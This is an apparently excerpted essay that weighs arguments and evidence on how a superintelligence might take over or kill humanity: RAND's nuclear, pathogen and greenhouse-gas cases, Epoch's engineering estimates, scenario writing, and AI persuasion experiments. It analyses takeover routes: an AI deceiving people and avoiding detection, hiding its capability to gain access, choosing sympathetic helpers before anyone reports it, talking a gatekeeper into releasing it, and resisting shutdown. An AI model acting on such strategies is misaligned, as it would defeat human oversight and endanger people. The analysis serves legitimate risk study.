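Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if the planner took one action or another, and these tests mostly leave them out. Scott Alexander, a blogger who argued in July that AI superforecasters had arrived, says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AIs were still worse than the best people at such questions.

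Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025, before the bots caught up. They were surprised that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them supporters, and said these people might not have understood the thesis. They evidently don't want their worldview to depend on how good the latest model is. It could also still hold if their forecasting prediction failed, because forecasting elections better than anyone doesn't by itself give an AI power over the results. But they would lose one of their two examples of a performance ceiling close to human level.

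### What defenders concede and what they reject

People who expect a superintelligence to prevail can accept much of this. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right that institutions adopt new technology slowly. It also grants that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, since the most powerful people aren't the cleverest. It replies that powerful people hire clever ones, and that an AI could hire both people and other AIs. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* agrees that no AI would be omniscient, but says it wouldn't need to be. He imagines an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually clever people who think at a hundred times human speed and operate trillions of robots. Such a system would clearly be far more capable than us even if it couldn't predict next month's weather. But much of that advantage comes from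 the robots, and how an AI would get them is part of what the critics are asking.

Defenders reject the claim that people are already close to the limit on the tasks that matter. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that we understand too little to tell how random the world is, since a pattern nobody has noticed looks like noise. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether people are near the limit on any particular task. There turned out to be plenty of room to improve on human performance in predicting protein structure, but there is none in predicting coin tosses.

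Barak and Edelman concede that AIs will surpass people at hacking, engineering and scientific discovery. Defenders can also argue from this that a hostile system might not need superhuman strategy. It could break into a server this week, earn money next month and then decide how to use it. Because it could check the result of each step before choosing the next, it wouldn't need a ten-year forecast. Barak and Edelman answer that people would also have short-term AIs to secure their servers and watch for intruders.

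## The case for examining each route

Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence gives much advantage in long-range strategy. A critic could leave that question open and still argue that nobody should be confident a superintelligence would get its way until someone has described at least one route in enough detail for others to check, and it has held up.

Many people outside the field also ask how AI could kill everyone. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, one of the first questions people asked in response was how that could happen.

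### Can anyone test a claim about unnamed routes?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making claims that no evidence could count against. The three aren't neutral, since they run Mechanize, an AI company, and they open by saying that their critics think the company's work will destroy the world. They want a theory that also makes predictions about today's weaker AIs, so that people can test it before relying on it. They don't expect anyone to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

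Most of Barnett and colleagues' essay is about what AIs want, not what they could do. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI's friendly behaviour as weak evidence that it is friendly, because its developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. They say the cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

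The charge applies equally to routes. If believers answer every failed route by saying the AI would have thought of something else, no failure will count against their claim.

The claim that some route would work is hard to refute partly because of its logical form. It resembles the claim that there is a black swan somewhere, which a single black swan would prove but no number of white swans would refute. For the same reason, no list of failed routes can prove that no route would work. The believer's claim would therefore be hard to refute even if the believer were honest, but the believer still has to give a reason for expecting a working route to exist.

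People sometimes have an excellent reason to believe that an example exists without being able to find it. London has nearly nine million people, and nobody has as many as a million hairs on their head, so at least two Londoners must have the same number of hairs. This argument works without identifying them because we know roughly how many Londoners there are and how many hairs a head can hold. The general arguments for expecting a superintelligence to find a route rely on much less certain premises.

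Defenders answer the charge of unfalsifiability by saying that a test has to compare two predictions. Suppose two people both expect AIs to become steadily more capable and to pursue long-term plans, and disagree only about whether people will lose control at the end. Nothing they observe before then will favour either of them, so the optimist's forecast is as untestable as the pessimist's. This is fair, but forecasts can still differ in how much they rule out. Someone who predicts rain tomorrow risks being wrong, unlike someone who says it may or may not rain. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares have been making forecasts of the second kind. They say the pair failed to predict that AIs with today's language abilities would be easy to make friendly, and then claimed that their theory was compatible with this all along.

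On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that Barnett and colleagues accept only empirical evidence. Theory can justify confidence about things nobody has tried. Engineers trust their calculations for an unbuilt bridge, but they do so because the same theory has worked for thousands of other bridges. Untestable claims are a problem mainly when people hold them with great confidence.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the claim that people will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. They point out that many things are neither harmless nor all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice and correct problems.

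If they are right, people would also learn about routes during that stage, because AIs of middling ability would attempt small thefts or escapes and everyone would see which ones worked. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs are like dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, however quickly they grew. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows anything about raising dragons, while developers have made language models more controllable from one version to the next. The small attempts would provide good evidence about the methods AIs tried, but little about any method an AI was saving until it was stronger.

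### RAND's three cases

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes a similar complaint in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He writes that forecasts of extinction by AI are "better understood as prophecies", because they all involve untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. He had tried to do better in May 2025, when he and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report that examines particular ways an AI might kill everyone.

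In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains the method. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out for that, and they set out to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Success meant the death of every human being, not just the collapse of civilisation. They then looked at how an AI might exploit three commonly perceived threats to human existence, namely nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate.

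**Nuclear war.** The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could give AI a part in the decision, an AI could deceive the people who decide, or it could take control of the weapons systems without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus warheads held by nine countries, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Vermeer expects that such a war would be cataclysmic but some people would survive.

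**Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of the world's 8.1 billion people to leave only 5,000. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality of nearly 100%. But people would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out.

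**Geoengineering** is the deliberate alteration of the climate. The team found that an AI couldn't cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave people nowhere to live. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and said it might disprove their hypothesis, though they were unclear about what an AI would contribute. The AI would have to organise the manufacturing and hide it from international monitoring. That would be difficult, since even over ten years the factories would have to produce tens of millions of tonnes a year.

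These findings are less reassuring than some people make them sound. According to the Los Angeles Times column, the team thought they should probably rule out extinction. Vermeer himself writes that it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone, but not absurd to say one could.

The team also identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
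- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer says that an AI would need all four to succeed. He also thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

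This list may matter more to the dispute than the separate findings, because it consists of shared prerequisites. If we assume a hostile objective, three of them remain. The hardest today is probably operating without human maintainers. According to the paper, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

Three cases can't establish that no route exists. The team chose threats that people already worried about, and a superintelligence might invent others. The team also accepts that an attacker could combine several methods, so that no single one would have to reach everybody, and that a small group of survivors might die out in the next natural disaster. Still, close scrutiny can weaken the sceptic's case. The team expected to find no scenario that could kill everyone, but found one that possibly could, using chemicals that industry already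 knows how to make.

### Control first, extinction later

Some critics of the RAND study think it used the wrong threshold by asking whether an AI could kill everyone. Conquerors rarely do that. When the Dutch army surrendered in May 1940, within a day of German bombers destroying the centre of Rotterdam, the invasion had killed a few thousand people in a country of nearly nine million. An AI might similarly take control by convincing people that resistance was hopeless. If its goal was to kill them, it could do so later by any method.

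Taking power first would make several of RAND's requirements easier to meet. An AI that already ruled the world wouldn't have to hide its chemical plants or hurry to find isolated villages. It would still eventually have to manage without human maintainers, but it could spend decades building robots to replace them.

This is a good reply to anyone who cites the study as evidence that people would keep control, which the study didn't examine. But it doesn't remove the need for a route. The Dutch surrendered because the German army was already in the country and its bombers could come back. An AI would need a comparable way to make people obey, and a critic can ask for just as much detail about it. The occupiers also relied on Dutch officials, railway workers and police to run the country. An AI that ruled through people would be vulnerable to their disobedience until it could do without them.

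### Working out what AIs could build

Some takeover stories rely on technology that doesn't exist yet, such as Sable's microscopic factories. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a fast-growing population of superhuman AIs would probably develop things like molecular nanotechnology (machines built to atomic precision) within a year or two. Epoch finds it quite plausible that AIs could quickly become much better than human experts once they had automated AI research. But it says hardly anyone has worked out how hard it would be for such AIs to build particular technologies. It proposes a procedure with three steps:

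1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. For example, it might be a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. Make explicit assumptions about the AIs. One might assume that each can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100 chip, and then specify how many there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control.
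3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

One can then vary the assumptions and see how the estimate changes. If making the AIs think a hundred times faster cuts it only from ten years to nine, most of that time must be spent on something other than thinking.

The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics whether a technology nobody has built is feasible, and by what steps. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for the motion of rockets to argue that they could reach the speeds needed for space travel. In its usual form, the equation is

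Δ*v* = *v*ₑ × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the speed the rocket gains, *v*ₑ is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ is its mass at launch and *m*₁ is its mass after burning its fuel. In modern figures, getting into orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 km/s, so the rocket must weigh e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times as much at launch as when empty, which is difficult but possible. Gunpowder's exhaust moves at roughly 1 km/s, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much at launch as when empty.

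Tsiolkovsky could therefore reject gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel 41 years before any rocket reached space. Similarly, Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early when he proposed that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and television to nearly the whole world.

Epoch admits that it picked these examples because they succeeded, and that a full list of attempts might look much worse. But exploratory engineers have an easier task than most forecasters, since they only have to show that a technology is possible, not say when someone will build it. In one such study, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could within decades launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe.

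Epoch wants to add explicit assumptions about AI. It knows of only one public analysis that includes them, Damon Binder's work on how fast an economy with plentiful robot labour could expand its solar power.

### A lower bound but no upper bound

Epoch expects people to object that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves. It answers by starting with an easier case, a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If you could show that these AIs would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could surely do it too, even if you didn't know what methods they would use.

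This reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let *T* be the shortest time in which a group of AIs could develop the technology, and suppose that both groups have the same numbers, equipment and access. The smarter AIs can do anything the expert-level ones can, so

*T*(smarter) ≤ *T*(expert-level)

If the expert-level AIs would need five years, the smarter ones would need at most five. They might need almost all of that time, or only a month. If the expert-level AIs would need 500 years, the smarter ones would need at most 500, which is hardly any help to know. The method therefore sets a minimum on what a superintelligence could achieve but no maximum. If it finds no route, a superintelligence might still succeed, but anyone who expects success is relying on abilities beyond those of human experts. Epoch thinks knowing this would help, because people could then argue about which abilities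 those are.

We need a different kind of evidence to set a maximum, and physics provides some. No probe can reach a star ten light-years away in less than ten years, however clever its designer. The need for experiments sets a weaker limit, because if human experts would need five years of trials to develop something, a smarter system might learn the same things from fewer trials or from existing data. Much of the disagreement is about technologies that expert-level AIs might not develop quickly but that no known law of physics forbids.

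The inequality also holds only if the two groups are equal in number and have the same access. A billion AIs that each needed an H100 would require 60 to 80 times the computing power of all the AI chips operating at the end of 2025. At the recent rate of growth, the world would have that much computing power in about four years. But if a superintelligence needed a thousand times as much computing power as an expert-level AI, the same chips could run only a million superintelligences. Epoch's argument doesn't establish whether a million superintelligences could do as much as a billion experts.

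In a conflict, an AI's success also depends on its access, which people may restrict if they think it is very capable. A company might let a mediocre AI manage its servers but keep a brilliant one locked up. The brilliant AI could then achieve less, unless it hid its ability.

Karnofsky's argument about numbers works the same way as Epoch's. If a large population of human-level AIs could defeat us, an equally large population of smarter ones with the same access could too. This is why it matters so much whether his argument holds for human-level AIs.

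### Writing the story down

Epoch's procedure suits a single technology. A takeover would also involve companies, governments and a long series of reactions, which some researchers explore by writing scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed story of the next few years that ends with AIs able to take control from humanity. He wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He made his best guess about the first year, then used it as the starting point for the next, and so on. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviews him about how the earlier scenario turned out.

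Kokotajlo doesn't expect every detail of a story to come true, but he finds that writing one changes how plausible a possibility seems to him. Sometimes a future he had dismissed as crazy turns out to be a series of steps that each make sense, and sometimes he finds a plot hole he can't fix. He also thinks stories stop people from talking past each other, as they often do when they argue about abstractions such as "fast" and "slow" takeoff.

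Writing the story also raised questions he wouldn't otherwise have asked. He first wondered what chatbots would say about their own feelings, and how their makers would respond, when he reached the relevant year.

Kokotajlo's predictions were good for a story written five years ahead. He correctly expected companies to move from text predictors to chatbots, then to systems that write notes to themselves before answering, and then to agents, and he got the timing roughly right. He also foresaw the American restrictions on selling chips to China, but dated them two years too late. These are Kokotajlo's and Collier's own judgements, and nobody scored the predictions by a fixed rule.

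Kokotajlo's mistakes are at least as useful for thinking about routes. He imagined AI assistants that played video games with their users, and now says he should have done more arithmetic on what that would cost. Epoch's third step would require that arithmetic. He also expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate ideological camps by 2026. He thinks the methods he described are technically possible, so companies may not have wanted to use them, though he isn't sure how much propaganda there has been. A hostile AI wouldn't share the companies' reluctance, so this mistake is only a weak reason to doubt that persuasion would work for it.

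He also expected new chip factories much sooner than they arrived. Collier wonders whether people who expect rapid progress typically forget how long it takes to build things. Kokotajlo disagrees, and points out that the same story had no self-driving cars and no economic growth from AI in 2026. The error about factories is a reason to check construction times in any takeover scenario, though one story can't settle whether such errors are typical.

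Readers can check a story one piece at a time. 80,000 Hours partly did this for its retelling of the Sable story by listing sources on how realistic it is. The list covers seven points, and only one, biological risk, concerns a means of harming people. The others are about how AIs might improve themselves or behave, for instance by resisting shutdown or recognising when someone is testing them. Elsewhere the page cites a real case of cyber-espionage that AI helped to carry out. So the sources mostly support the story's account of what Sable would try, and contain much less evidence about whether it would succeed.

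### Why defenders need to know the routes

Even someone certain that a superintelligence would find a way to win has a practical reason to study the routes. A homeowner who is sure a professional burglar could get in somehow would still want to know which window doesn't lock.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) continues this approach, reporting on a series of exercises built around one scenario, "viral uplift". It proposes that the United States improve its biological surveillance and early-warning systems, its monitoring of proliferation, and its intelligence and counterintelligence. Vermeer's recommendations in Scientific American also follow from the cases he studied. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. All of these would also protect people from other people, so they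 would be worth having even if no AI ever turned hostile.

Each of these measures protects against only some routes. Disease surveillance would not stop an AI that gained control by running companies so well that nobody dared to replace it. How much this matters depends on whether anyone could list all the serious routes. If there are only a few, governments can guard each one while companies continue developing AI. But if a superintelligence would always find another, guarding the known routes only delays a catastrophe, and it would be safer not to build it. Vermeer rejects a shutdown because he thinks people care too much about the benefits of AI to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. Someone who thinks the list of routes is endless would consider the catastrophe much less uncertain than he does.

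Some of this scrutiny also can't take place in public. A complete and convincing plan for a biological attack would help anyone who wanted to carry one out, so responsible researchers publish their conclusions but withhold the dangerous details. Outsiders then have to take some conclusions on trust. A sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence that a route would work, but can't expect to see the whole plan for the most dangerous routes.

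## Persuading people

Persuasion is one of the few methods a superintelligence might use that researchers can test on volunteers and report in full. Most takeover scenarios also rely on it at some point.

People disagree widely about how much words alone could achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor predict in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a mind faster and better than a human's "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

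### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations, and published their plans before collecting the data. The first three experiments measured changes in opinion. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI.

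The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters from the world championships. The third experiment added 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The experts had time to research their issues and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour.

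In the first two experiments, the AIs moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points more than the neutral chat did, and the debaters' effect was 6 points smaller than the AIs'. In the third, the canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 less than the AIs. No individual debater or layperson beat the AI average. These are large gaps for a test of persuasion, but a shift of 14 points might only take someone from mild opposition to mild support.

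The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. This narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but didn't close it. In the same experiment, the researchers slowed some of the AIs to the debaters' pace and limited their messages to about the same length as the debaters'. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target each day until the average length was right.

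| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

The coached debaters tied with an AI that wrote as little and as slowly as they did. Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more in the time available.

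### What the extra words contained

The unrestricted AIs made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed ones made about 12. Across the 13 groups of humans and AIs in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues detected no further advantage from being an AI once they allowed for the number of claims. Humans who said they had relied on stories or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

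The claims didn't need to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false (correlation 0.05).

The evidence about claims is weaker than the evidence about speed. The researchers slowed the AIs at random, so they know that slowing them reduced persuasion. Slowing them lowered the ratings for strong arguments and for learning something the most, but it also made the conversations less enjoyable and left people feeling less understood. Claims might partly be a proxy for some other feature of a long, quick answer.

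The experiment's rules may also have increased the AI's lead. Nobody could paste text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. These rules kept them from using a chatbot, but also from using the prepared paragraphs a real campaign worker might use.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), an earlier and larger study, compared 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Models told to use certain techniques that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than models given the simple instruction.

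Extra training also increased persuasion. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and had it choose among a dozen or more candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Holding a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than showing people a single written message.

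Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, a smaller effect than many people feared. But these AIs knew only a few things about each person, such as their age, party and initial opinion. Nobody has tested an AI that knows far more about someone, such as one that has read ten years of their emails.

Persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a model that runs out of good evidence "has to start grasping at straws". However, falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent facts led it to make more false claims without making it more persuasive.

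### Weaker results for AI

Other studies have found no advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons and found a negligible difference between language models and people, of 0.02 standard deviations. It covered few studies, and results varied a lot with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation. The near-zero average can therefore include some designs in which AI is more persuasive than people and others in which it is less persuasive.

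In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. Independent raters judged it the winner 51.2% of the time, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. The raters thought it clearer and more confident than the humans, but about equal on most questions of substance, such as evidence and originality.

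These results suggest that the AI's lead depends on the setting, and people may do better in a formal debate than in a rapid exchange of text. They don't contradict the later experiments, which used newer models and measured changes of opinion in the person the AI was talking to.

### From opinions to actions

A hostile AI would need people to do things, and changing their opinions might not be enough. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured real donations. After talking to an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, or to one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

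Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3p per person and the canvassers by 6.6p. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on these figures. That ratio is quite uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is more certain, with a plausible range of 11.3p to 18.1p.

In other experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AIs tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing meant going to another website, giving a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

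Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, how much an AI changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to how much it increased signing, with a correlation of 0.05. Supplying facts about the issue was the best method for changing minds but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while combining all the methods raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

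The AIs mostly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, but mostly got action from people who already supported the cause. So an AI that needed help might do better to look for sympathisers than to convert opponents. For the same reason, the finding about speed and claims may not apply to actions. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* (2026), an interview with Hackenburg, describes slowing AIs down as a safeguard that companies and regulators could use. The experiments support this for opinions, but none tested whether a slower AI would also collect less money or fewer signatures.

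### Comparison with real campaigns

The petition effects are at least as large as many from real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed randomised experiments on petition signing, including field studies of face-to-face canvassing and direct messaging, and found that the effects in those experiments were comparable to their own and often smaller. The comparison is rough because the reviewed studies differ a great deal from one another.

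Campaigns usually have a harder job because they first have to get people's attention, whereas these participants had agreed to take part and were being paid. Suppose an AI raises signing by 20 percentage points among people who complete a conversation, but only one person in fifty (an illustrative figure) would complete one unpaid. If the AI has no effect on the rest, it raises signing by 0.4 points across everyone it contacts. Hackenburg and colleagues think the difficulty of keeping people in long political conversations is perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside a survey.

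In its real fundraising, AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors over seven years, an average of about £36.50 each. These figures leave out everyone who said no, so they don't give a success rate. But they show that canvassers sometimes persuade strangers to give much more than the £1 at stake in the experiment. Nobody has tested whether AI's lead would hold for donations of £36.50.

The canvassers also worked without most of what they normally rely on. In earlier field experiments, long conversations with canvassers had lasting effects on political attitudes, but in these text chats the canvassers' effect was gone a few months later. Face-to-face contact may explain the difference, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

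The AI's effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, between five and ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a test with a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the human persuaders showed a lasting effect on donations. Such fading would matter a lot to an AI that needed lasting political support, but hardly at all to one that needed to get a password from someone the same day.

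### Requests that cost something

None of these experiments asked anyone to do something dangerous, illegal or seriously expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier evaluation of AI persuasion in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others donated a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity anyway, so such tests are weak evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. The same objection applies to the £1 donations and the petitions.

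Researchers can't easily fill this gap, since ethics boards are unlikely to let them try to persuade volunteers to ruin themselves. Incidents outside the laboratory provide a little evidence. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused. We can infer little from one refusal about how other people would respond, or about a more capable agent.

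The best-known attempt to test persuasion on a demanding request is a role-play. In 2002, Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought it would be safe to build a superintelligence if it could only communicate with its makers by text. He offered to play the AI while the other person played its gatekeeper. They would talk in a private chat for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper didn't agree to let the AI out, Yudkowsky would pay $10, or $20 in the second game.

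Yudkowsky won both games. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he lost some later ones. He wrote rules based on these first games, under which the AI couldn't win by trickery or by offering real money to the person playing the gatekeeper. The AI won only if the gatekeeper chose to release it, and the gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none. Both players kept the conversation secret, partly so that readers couldn't tell themselves they would have resisted.

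Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are still evidence against the claim that no conversation could change a determined gatekeeper's mind, since an ordinary human apparently did it twice. But the gatekeepers knew that nothing terrible would happen if they gave in, and guards in a real laboratory would have much more to lose. Because the conversations are secret, nobody can tell whether Yudkowsky's arguments would have worked outside a game.

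### Is there a ceiling?

The experiments give some reason to expect diminishing returns. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive, and a hundred times as much about 3.2. They also estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, training and instructions they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. The newer AIs that beat the debaters averaged 13.9 points. The two studies used different issues, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a sharp rise in persuasive power.

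The reader's time also sets a limit. Slowing the AI cut its claims from 37 to 12 and its effect by 4.2 points. If every doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, then each doubling is worth

4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points

At that rate, another 10 points would require more than 500 claims. At the same number of words per claim, an AI would have to write about 25,000 words, more than anyone reads in 14 minutes. The unrestricted AIs already answer in under a second, so a superintelligence couldn't gain much more just by writing faster and would have to find better things to say.

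A superintelligence might well find more persuasive methods. The estimate about computing describes today's methods, and the same study found that two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. In these experiments, AI had roughly twice the canvassers' effect on opinions and three times their effect on donations, so it can be more persuasive than people. The researchers also tested conversations between strangers that lasted minutes. An AI that someone consults every day for years could earn their trust, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or keep fading.

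The average effect may also be the wrong thing to measure. A politician needs to persuade millions of voters, but a confined AI might need only one operator, and an AI on the internet could approach many people until someone agreed. Its difficulty would then be that people who refuse can report it. Suppose it approaches one person at a time, each has a probability *a* of agreeing to help and *r* of reporting it, and the first report gets it stopped. The chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

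*a* / (*a* + *r*)

If one person in a thousand would help the AI and one in ten would report it, the chance is about 1%. If the AI were persuasive enough that ten times as many people would help, the chance would still be only 9%. But if it could recognise sympathetic people in advance, so that one in twenty of those it asked would help and one in a hundred would report it, the chance would be 83%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that choosing whom to ask could matter more than eloquence. The petition experiments are consistent with this, since sympathisers were the most likely to act.

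### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The evidence doesn't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. They wrote about persuading people to act against their own interest, and they compared AI with trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools. The experiments tested persuasion only on opinions, signatures and small amounts of money. The canvassers and debaters worked alone and couldn't even paste text. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. If slow typing counts as one, they could discount much of the AI's lead over the debaters.

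Their reason for the prediction has held up less well. If skilled people were already near the limit of persuasion, AI shouldn't have beaten them so clearly on opinions and donations. There could still be a low limit that applies only to harmful requests, but that claim needs a separate argument. A plausible one is that people examine a request more carefully when they could lose their savings or their job by agreeing to it. Participants with a pound at stake had little reason to be that careful.

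The restriction to self-interest may protect people less than it seems to. Someone who sends her savings to a fraudster usually believes that she is making an investment or helping a relative, so the fraudster doesn't have to persuade her to harm herself knowingly. An AI could deceive people in the same way, and the participants in these experiments were very poor at noticing false claims. However, they couldn't check what they read with a friend or a bank, as people facing a costly decision often can.

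## Earning money and paying people

Felix Johnson, an experienced shop worker in San Francisco, thinks technology booms have mostly been bad for his city. In April 2026 he took a job under an AI manager anyway, for $24 an hour and no health benefits, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). The AI could hire him without changing his mind about technology, as long as it offered a wage he would accept.

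Paying people therefore avoids much of the difficulty of persuading them. The effects of a conversation fade within months, but most employees keep working as long as they are paid. Money also buys things that conversation can't produce, such as servers, vehicles and laboratory equipment, often from sellers who don't ask what they are for. That is why Mowshowitz's dull plan begins with getting money. Defenders of such plans often assume that a superintelligence could get vast sums within days or weeks and spend them as it liked.

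### Shops run by AI agents

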